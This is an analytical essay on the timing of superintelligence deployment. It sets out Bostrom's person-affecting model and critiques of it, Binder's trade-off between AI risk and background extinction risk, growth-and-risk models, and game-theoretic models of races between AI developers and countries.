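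Someone whose life is hard also loses less if the launch fails and gains more if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure. He argues that an even earlier launch is favoured by prioritarianism, the widely held view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. The younger populations of poor countries are not a reason for a later launch, because people there do not have more years left on average than people in rich countries.

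The best time to launch depends on what makes someone badly off. The old have the strongest claim if it is having few years left, but the young do if it is having lived few years so far, and then the launch should come later. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a drug would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to the drug merely for having lived less.

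A related view holds that about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. This view would make the best wait considerably longer, because old people would have little to gain from a launch and young people would have much to lose. Bostrom replies that extra years seem worthless only because old age now brings illness, pain and loneliness. He notes that old people value their time even under those conditions. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

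The argument about poor people also assumes that they would receive the treatments. Another commenter on Bostrom's post suggested that the rich might keep life extension for themselves. Suppose that after a successful launch a tenth of humanity could expect to live another 1,400 years and everyone else another 40, as before. The average would be 176 years, and by the now-or-never rule a 77% risk of extinction would be tolerable, even though nine people in ten would face that risk for no gain in life expectancy.

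### The promise of longer life

Several readers thought the 1,400-year figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate a point. A higher figure would change little. Even if a successful launch eliminated death, the best wait in the 10% example would fall only from 9.4 to 9.1 years.

If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the same example would be 19.5 years, and the risk would have to fall to about 6% before launch. At 1% progress, where launching at once is best in the original model, the best wait would be 74 years, and most people alive today would not live to see the launch. The case for haste therefore depends on superintelligence doing far more than curing a few major diseases, and doing it soon enough to benefit people alive today.

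It also requires that only superintelligence could deliver effective anti-ageing treatments. Bostrom accepts that getting them another way would justify a much longer delay. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. Most of them could still expect to be alive, and about as many would die during those 50 years of safety work as would die in less than 10 years today.

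A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely life-extending treatments are, even though he admits they could greatly change the answer. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause late. He thought present methods of cryonics, which freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them later, had a decent chance of working, but hardly anyone uses them. He gave no probabilities, so the objection stands. His tables effectively assume no great medical advance against ageing during the wait, except where he models one separately.

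### Gambling with everyone's life

Many readers found a tolerable risk of 97% absurd. The commenter who corrected the table pointed to a footnote where Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone dies. By the same calculation, it would be worth killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, and the original gamble is even worse to anyone who cares even slightly about later generations, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

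Bostrom answered that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. In the simple model, a launch at that risk would raise life expectancy, but the model ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected numbers are the same. The killing would also leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which matters to people who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances.

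His later models lower the limit. With 3% discounting, a doubled quality of life and risk aversion, the tolerable risk in a now-or-never choice is about 61%, which is still far more than most people would knowingly accept. The risk people accept can also be high when they are free to wait. As the commenter pointed out, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, people in the basic timing model launch when it reaches 32%. The 97% figure comes from the crudest version of the argument, but all the versions imply accepting a large chance of extinction.

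### Children, parents and the survival of humanity

The models count only how long and how well each person lives. In a comment on Bostrom's post, Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand.

On the first point, Bostrom replied that people love their parents as well as their children. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a grandson might accept an earlier one for his grandmother's, so he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world, since most already rely on technology they cannot explain. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

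That last reply is a major concession, because the people who have the wish are alive today. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the paper's moral view to that of someone who would kill any number of people to avoid dying. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. As a test, he imagined that everyone became infertile but lived happily to the end of their lives, and said nearly any politician would call this a catastrophe. Bostrom answered that governments still come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally, since they spend far more on present citizens and leave large debts to later generations. Both can be right, because people may care much less about the future than about themselves and still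 care enough to change the best launch date.

A modest concern for humanity's survival can lengthen the wait from months to a decade, according to calculations by the commenter who programmed the model. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress, purely self-interested people should wait eight months, which gives them about 1,120 expected years of life. If they were willing to give up 10% of that for the sake of later generations, they could wait 11 years. They would still expect more than 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. The wait can be longer still on a fully impersonal view. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) likewise finds that selfish actors should accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole.

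### Häggström's critique

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances, although he counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI. Like Kulveit, he objects that the analysis replaces what people want with a calculation of their well-being. He expects that the average person would react with disbelief if offered a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He argues that it would be paternalistic to tell such people that they misunderstand their own interests and then risk their lives for a benefit they never asked for.

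He notes that the paper does not discuss consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he concedes might be too much, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom gave a partial answer. Bostrom wrote that a surgical patient makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the risks to help the patient choose, and that the same analysis is useful whoever ought to decide about AI. This justifies making the calculation but gives nobody permission to act on it, and a majority could reasonably refuse a gamble that is worth taking according to the formula.

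Häggström also observes that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in the models, even at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only when safety work makes no progress. With progress of even 0.1% a year, the best choice is to wait almost 17 years. He describes the paper as a call to rush ahead, which is fair for its advice about reaching AGI but leaves out the pause Bostrom recommends before full deployment.

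Häggström's angriest charge is that Bostrom, by adopting the person-affecting view and leaving the impersonal one for later, can make a striking case for speed and then deny having recommended anything. He fears what policymakers might do with that case. Bostrom has said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct. He regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture of views and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. In the paper, he also disclaims support for any particular policy.

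Bostrom qualifies his argument, but he leaves the qualifications out of some of his boldest sentences. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for superintelligence without adding that this holds only for someone who sets aside future generations. He writes in the working paper that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version he posted on LessWrong he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

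## Whether waiting lowers the total risk of extinction

If safety research makes progress, waiting lowers the risk that superintelligence ends in catastrophe. But it also leaves more time for nuclear war, engineered diseases or other dangers to wipe out humanity before superintelligence arrives. Anyone mainly concerned with humanity's survival has to consider both risks. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder calculated the launch date that minimizes the total risk.

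Binder assumes that humanity faces a yearly chance *b* of extinction from other causes and can launch superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe forever. If not, humanity dies out. The only goal is to reach the safe outcome, so the lives of people who grow old and die during the wait count for nothing. When the launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, the chance that humanity survives a launch after *t* years is:

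S(*t*) = e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch. Another year of waiting lowers the first by a proportion *b* and raises the second by a proportion *rp*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the launch risk at that moment. The best time to launch comes when the two are equal:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *b*/*r*

Any wait at all is worthwhile only if *rp*₀/(1 − *p*₀) is greater than *b* at the start.

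### A worked example

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Waiting then helps if the background risk is below 2.6% a year. The table gives humanity's chance of survival for two levels of background risk below that threshold.

| Launch after | Risk at launch | Survival if background risk is 0.1% a year | Survival if it is 1% a year |
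|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 8.6% | 91% | 84% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 96% | 80% |
| 29 years | 0.9% | 96% | 74% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95% | 61% |

The best wait is about 29 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year and about 8 years if it is 1%. Most of the benefit comes early. At 0.1%, the first ten years of waiting raise the chance of survival from 80% to 92%, and the last nine of the 29 add less than one percentage point. If the background risk were actually 1%, a government that waited 29 years would have a lower chance of survival than one that launched immediately.

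Binder also concludes that, however safety research goes, humanity should never wait so long that the background risk alone adds up to the risk of launching today. In the example, that limit is 223 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year and 22 years if it is 1%. If the background risk never falls towards zero, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, because waiting forever would make extinction certain.

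### Eight months or 29 years

With the same starting risk and the same safety progress, Bostrom's formula for people alive today gives a wait of about eight months. It is almost identical to Binder's formula, but uses each person's yearly chance of dying, 2.5%, instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. The difference between eight months and Binder's 29 years therefore comes from a moral choice about whose survival counts, and new facts about AI would not remove it.

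Part of the gap comes from Bostrom's death rate, which is too high for the next decade. With the actual rate of about 0.8% a year, his formula gives almost 11 years. That is longer than Binder's answer when the background risk is 1% a year, so the two moral views could nearly agree if the background risk were high enough. At 0.1% a year, their answers still differ widely. Launching after eight months would give humanity an 81% chance of survival instead of 96%. Waiting 29 years would mean about 1.8 billion deaths at today's rate, some of which a superintelligence might have prevented.

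Governments may also put their own survival ahead of humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack faces a higher *b* than humanity does. If its *b* is 1%, it will launch once the risk falls to 8.7%, although humanity would do better to wait until it falls to 0.9%. Binder warns that publishing a new safety technique could then increase the danger, if it brings the launch risk below the government's limit but not humanity's. In the model, however, the risk would soon have fallen to the government's limit anyway, so publication does harm only if something would otherwise have stopped the launch or delayed it further.

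### How dangerous the wait would be

Asteroids are a poor reason to hurry, although Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the alternative to making AGI go well is to "wait for the asteroid to hit". Ord puts the chance that an asteroid causes an existential catastrophe at about one in a million per century. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), cites an estimate that all natural dangers together carry a risk below one in 870,000 a year, based on the long-run record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species.

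The larger dangers come from people. The next table adds up the non-AI estimates in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and, for each total, gives the best length of wait in the example above. It assumes that the dangers are independent and spread evenly over the century.

| Dangers counted | Chance per century | Chance per year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 94 years |
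| Also nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.3% | 0.003% | 62 years |
| Also engineered pandemics | 3.6% | 0.04% | 38 years |
| Also other and unforeseen dangers from human activity | 8.7% | 0.09% | 30 years |

The total is close to the 0.1% a year used in the worked example, but nearly all of it comes from the last two rows, which have the least evidence behind them. "Other" dangers include nanotechnology and lasting dictatorship, and nobody can have data on unforeseen dangers. Ord also made these estimates for the century he expects, which presumably includes advanced AI. A century of waiting might be safer or more dangerous than that.

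Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. The best wait would be 40 years if all of them were too high by that much, and 20 if all were too low. In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA is surprised by how high Ord put the "other" and "unforeseen" categories, and thinks that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude may be appropriate. If the total were ten times too high, the best wait would be about 52 years. If it were ten times too low, it would be about 9.

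The blogger Scott Alexander expects much worse, putting the chance that a world without AI ends up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within 100 years at more than 50%. That figure includes economic collapse as well as extinction, but even if the whole 50% were existential risk, it would come to 0.7% a year and the best wait would still be 11 years. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* quotes Alexander and replies that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth for 45 years without catastrophe. That is weak evidence, because even at 0.7% a year the chance of getting through 45 years safely is 73%.

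*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) compares these dangers with a guess that the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. It identifies other new technologies as the strongest reason for haste. An aligned superintelligence could help humanity survive the invention of dangerous pathogens or nanotechnology if it arrived first. If it came later, people would have to survive those inventions without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. Ord's estimates of the risk from these technologies over a century add up to roughly the same as his 10% for AI.

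Whether to wait another year depends on how much that year changes each risk, so comparing total risks is misleading. By the paper's guess, each year of waiting lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point and adds less than a tenth of a point of risk from everything else. On those numbers, humanity should wait the full 50 years, until the risk from launching superintelligence reaches zero, and would have about a 96% chance of surviving that long. Governments could also slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which would lower the background risk without taking time away from alignment research.

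### Whether weaker AI raises the background risk

Other risks would change during a wait. In *The Precipice Revisited*, written four years after his book, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen because the worst paths for emissions and warming had become less likely. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, as the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States neared expiry and funding for arms control was collapsing. He still knew of no scientifically established way that a war with current arsenals would cause extinction, but he expected the arsenals to grow.

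Ord also expected language models to increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities. Very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that one of them succeeds rises as more people gain the means. Halting work on superintelligence while leaving such models in use would not remove this danger, and copies of the models might spread during the halt.

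AI systems could also cause harm without a malicious user. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of operating the current one. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. In Gan's analysis, slowing down adds months of exposure to current models and makes each advance less dangerous only if the extra time improves safety knowledge. A pause prevents new advances while it lasts, but exposure to current models continues.

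If weaker AI raised the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best wait in the example would fall from 29 years to 8. This is a problem for Bostrom's advice to pause late, because a world that paused earlier would live with less dangerous systems while it waited. However, its researchers would also have weaker models to study.

Background risk can also fall during a wait. Before COVID-19, new vaccines usually took many years to develop, but several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year. Ord is also hopeful about genetic sequencing that can identify unknown pathogens, better air filtration, and germ-killing ultraviolet light, none of which depends on superintelligence. But Nora Belrose, quoted in the same post as Alexander, worries that a world government strong enough to enforce a ban would make permanent tyranny much more likely. If she is right, the delay itself would add to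 the background risk.

### Why faster progress might be safer

Binder considers the timing of one technology, but an argument about technology as a whole leads to the opposite conclusion. Aschenbrenner's original *Existential Risk and Growth* based this argument on the tendency of richer societies to spend more on safety. His later work with Philip Trammell starts with a simpler reason that does not depend on wealth.

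Suppose that each level of technology *A* carries its own yearly risk δ(*A*), and that humanity passes through the levels in a fixed order. The risk it accumulates is the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

X = ∫ δ(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*

Here *v*(*A*) is the speed of progress at level *A*, and the chance of survival is e^(−X). If a dangerous stage carries a risk of 0.2% a year and lasts 50 years, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it. At double the speed, the stage lasts 25 years and the chance rises to 95%. Faster progress may raise the risk in the next few years, since it brings dangerous technologies sooner, but it lowers the total risk.

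This assumes that advanced technology eventually makes the world very safe. Otherwise the yearly risk never falls towards zero, and catastrophe is eventually certain however fast technology develops. Stopping forever before the world reaches that safety would make an avoidable catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returned the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if such setbacks kept happening, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

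Their second reason is wealth. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the extra consumption. As people grow richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk then rises, reaches a peak and falls, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. In the model, the yearly risk is:

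δ = *cA*^α*x*^β

The constant *c* sets the overall level of risk, and *x* is the share of possible consumption that society enjoys. Risk rises with technology unless society lowers *x*, for example by banning dangerous processes or paying to detect pandemics. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if each doubling of consumption is worth less to people than the one before.

In the 2024 version, technology itself adds risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think answers Thorstad's objection to the earlier model. But they also assume that β is greater than α, so a society can always become safer by keeping its consumption fixed and spending all further gains on protection. MIRI would disagree about superintelligence today, because it believes developers don't know how to make such a system safe, however much they spend.

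In an illustrative simulation, today's risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, a figure taken from the economist Nicholas Stern, and begins to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small compared with the risks people attribute to superintelligence. At a risk of 0.1% a year, freezing all technology for ten years would add about one percentage point of risk, whereas ten years of safety research in the worked example lower the launch risk from 20% to 7%. In this model, the case against stopping forever is strong, but the case against a delay of a few decades is weak.

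### What reverses the result

The conclusion depends on risk building up with time. If the danger comes from introducing new technologies, going faster does not necessarily help. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly risk by 2^ζ but halves the time over which it builds up, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total, because each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. If society responds with the best possible safety policy, faster progress can be safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1, partly because one measure may protect against several dangers. For example, monitoring waste water can detect a pathogen from any laboratory, whereas safety equipment has to be installed in each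 one.

In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, takes the paper to show that "risk is not eliminated by waiting". But in a passage the newsletter quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth increases transition risk if the yearly danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. The best growth rate is then still above zero but limited.

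The result can also reverse if safety improves with time instead of with technology. In the paper's example, technology adds danger while safety tools and policies improve independently of it. Speeding up technology alone can then turn a real chance of survival into certain catastrophe. Advocates of delay believe AI is in this position because its capabilities are advancing faster than researchers, who need time, can understand them.

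Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper considers speeding up all technologies together. They say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for making pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of research as a whole. A pause confined to frontier AI is similarly selective. Their argument about general acceleration still partly applies to such a pause, because a superintelligence would probably speed up research in most other fields, so delaying it would also delay safety technologies.

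The wealth argument also depends on governments making sensible choices. Carl Shulman objected in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. In their model, one of the main benefits of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner, so they do not oppose such regulation.

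A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* pointed out that stagnation might be better than growth if risk is low now but would peak very high as growth continued. Stagnation would still end in extinction eventually, but at a risk of 0.003% a year, the total for Ord's better-understood dangers, that would take over 30,000 years on average. Someone who cared about the next thousand years, and not about indefinite survival, could reasonably prefer stagnation to a period of high risk.

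### Three numbers that nobody has measured

In the models, the answer depends on the launch risk (*p*₀), the rate of safety progress (*r*) and the background risk (*b*), all of which have to be estimated by judgment. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, someone who puts the launch risk at 5% should want to wait 16 years, and someone who puts it at 90% should want to wait 43. So people who disagree that widely about the danger can still agree that a long delay is worthwhile.

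They are less likely to agree if they differ about safety progress. When the launch risk is 20% and the background risk is 0.1%, waiting helps if research removes more than about 0.4% of the remaining risk each year. When the launch risk is 1%, research has to remove more than 9% a year. Barnett thinks that extinction from AI is very unlikely and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, and so can accept Binder's model and still want to launch at once. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research buys. If a pause made the eventual launch more dangerous, *r* would be negative and waiting would increase both risks.

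Binder's assumption that success ends all other danger matters just as much. If a safe launch left rival states with nuclear and biological weapons, some background risk would continue. Waiting adds only the part of the background risk that superintelligence would have removed. If it would have removed none, humanity could keep waiting without adding to the total risk for as long as safety research made any progress.

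## Waiting when rivals may not

Models of launch timing usually have one decision-maker who launches or waits on everyone's behalf. But a company or country that waits may let a less careful rival launch first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner making this case against a safety treaty in 2024. He argued that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, so the temptation to break an agreement would be too strong. Whether he is right depends on how rivals would respond. Game theory studies decisions like these, whose results depend on what others decide.

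### Two countries that can rush or wait

Carlsmith gives the example of a country that thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence while its rival holds back, 60% if the rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

The best choice also depends on how much the country values a world led by its rival. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a surviving world that it leads at 1, and one that its rival leads at *v*. If neither rushes, neither dominates, and the surviving world is worth the midpoint, (1 + *v*)/2. The table assumes that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

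| | Rival's victory is as bad as extinction (*v* = 0) | Rival's victory is half as good as its own (*v* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| It rushes, rival waits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| It waits, rival rushes | 0 | 0.20 |

If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, whichever column applies. If the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, so waiting is better when *v* is above about 0.11.

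When *v* is 0, and the rival sees things the same way, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each does better by rushing, yet both end up worse off than if both had waited. Only something outside the game, such as an enforced agreement, can keep them from racing. When *v* is 0.5, they are in a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Whether both are waiting or both are rushing, neither country gains by switching alone.

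In a stag hunt, waiting still requires trust that the rival will wait too. When *v* is 0.5, a country should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to do so, and when *v* is 0.2, that threshold rises to 84%. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling here, because a government that says its rival will never cooperate gives the rival a reason to race.

Waiting can be the best response even to a rival that rushes, if a second project adds danger. Suppose humanity survives a race only if both systems turn out safe, and their failures are independent. If both rush, the chance of survival is then 50% × 40%, or 20%, and staying out is better than joining whenever *v* is above one third.

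*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how dangerous superintelligence must be for the prisoner's dilemma to become a stag hunt, in which each side does best to wait if the other waits. In its model, winning brings a gain *W*, catastrophe brings a loss *D*, and neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds. The dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of catastrophe exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post uses this result to argue against the writer Hunter Ash, who had claimed that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%".

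The threshold can also be much higher than 50%. A commenter pointed out that winning might be worth more to a leader who would otherwise die of old age than their remaining years. With the figures in Bostrom's now-or-never model, the threshold would be 97%. A leader who reasoned that way would be in a prisoner's dilemma at almost any level of risk.

### How competition makes developers less careful

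*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between rival teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its system is safe with probability *s*. A team values its own success at 1, disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

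If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each of *n* teams chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when *μ* is 2, so teams can differ twice as much in capability as in safety.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 0% | 60% |
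| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In the model, less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Knowing rivals' progress also adds danger, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will cut corners to stay ahead, whereas one with a large lead can be careful. Each team chooses its level of safety only once, so the model leaves out negotiation and responses to what rivals do.

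Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. With more firms, each spends a larger share on speed. Once there are enough of them, they keep racing even though the firm that reaches AGI can expect to lose more than it gains. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This may be why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in it.

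Limiting each firm's resources, for example by rationing compute, always delays AGI in this model, but it makes AGI safer only when there are many firms. With few firms, extra resources can reduce the danger because firms spend some of them on safety.

Competition could greatly speed up AI development and increase its risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates software research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the risk is about 4%. The 18-month and 75% figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgment, so the comparison illustrates how competition works and is not a forecast. In the model, most of the difference comes from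 the contest for commercial leadership, and less comes from each company bearing only part of the harm it risks.

Restraint by a single company does some good in both models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, so the risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to every company.

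*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game cannot reproduce the fear of extinction, but the result suggests that a cautious leader should worry most about a rival desperate to catch up.

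### When restraint is in a rival's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked when a country would pause purely out of self-interest. In their model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing, which here means developing slowly and safely, so a country that pauses can still win. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its system if it raced and no chance if it paused. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe means a loss of *C* for both countries.

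In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable countries, where capability largely decides who wins, a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. By the paper's formulas, this gain is worth the risk if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries are in a stag hunt, in which each should pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the two limits would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, because countries with less to fear from defeat have less reason to gamble.

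Large differences in capability create another problem. If one country has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, then for *C* between about 1.0 and 3.7 the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader has little reason to take risks because it is likely to win anyway, but the follower's best chance of winning is to take them.

The model favours pausing by assuming that a paused programme is perfectly safe and that both countries agree on how much harm a catastrophe would do. The 15% figure is also weakly supported. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which many AI researchers put the chance of very bad outcomes at 10% or more, but those surveys did not cover how much of the danger a pause would remove.

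*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they advance their technology and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own technology advances at full speed, and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's does.

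The outcome depends on how the rate of disaster compares with the extra profit from going faster than is safe. For example, suppose *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and *g* is one half.

| Yearly rate of disaster when technology is ahead of safety | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 5% | They cannot sustain lasting restraint |
| 5% to 10% | They may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
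| Above (1 − *g*)*α* = 10% | Keeping pace is stable and an all-out race is not |

Firms that care only about profit can therefore restrain themselves if the danger is great enough. But Fudenberg and Koh add that if safety is already far behind, the leading firm keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. Restraint is therefore easiest to establish early, before technology gets far ahead of safety.

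Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, a cheat can build up a lead before anyone responds. If the firms in the example discount future profits at 15% a year and the rate of disaster is 5.5%, restraint lasts only if models stay hidden for no more than about a year. If the rate of disaster is 7%, the limit is almost five years, because cheating is more dangerous for the cheat as well.

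Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability usually increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion because the firms in their model can punish a rival that speeds up. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when developers can respond in some way other than racing harder, and it could make matters worse when they can't.

### Spending a lead on safety

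When a developer that is ahead pauses alone to work on safety, Carlsmith calls it "burning a lead". The pause can last longer than the lead itself. A follower that is six months behind may be moving quickly only because it copies the leader, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long the follower would then need to catch up:

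*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is about 4 and a six-month lead allows a pause of about 12 months. If the follower relies entirely on its own research and works at a steady speed, the pause can last only six months.

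How long the United States could pause alone therefore depends on its lead over China and how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. Gan uses a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, taken from the AI Futures Project. These figures are judgments for a scenario with an unnamed leader and follower, not measurements of the American lead. Public comparisons cannot establish that lead either, because they omit models that companies have not released.

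In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying, for instance through better security, would lengthen the possible pause from 12 months to about 15. That would lower the risk of catastrophe from 29% to 18%, compared with 80% if both countries raced throughout. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme. After a joint pause of two years, the risk is 7% if that assumption holds and 79% if the follower carries on with its own less careful programme.

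A leader's advantage in compute gives a rough idea of how long it could pause before much smaller projects caught up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The estimate ranges from 5 to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the compute could take from about 17 months to almost four years. Algorithms might improve more slowly if a pause left researchers with less compute for experiments, or faster if AI did more of the research.

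A developer without a lead can still drop out of the race. Carlsmith gives several reasons to do so, including a refusal to be the one who destroys humanity even if someone else would. The developer could then spend its resources on safety research and share the results, but it would have less influence over the systems its rivals built.

### Why an agreement may weaken with time

An agreement can allow a longer pause than a lead can, but Gan argues that growth in compute limits that time. If both countries stop frontier research but keep adding chips, the gap between their AI systems stays the same. But a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster. If compute doubles every six months, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

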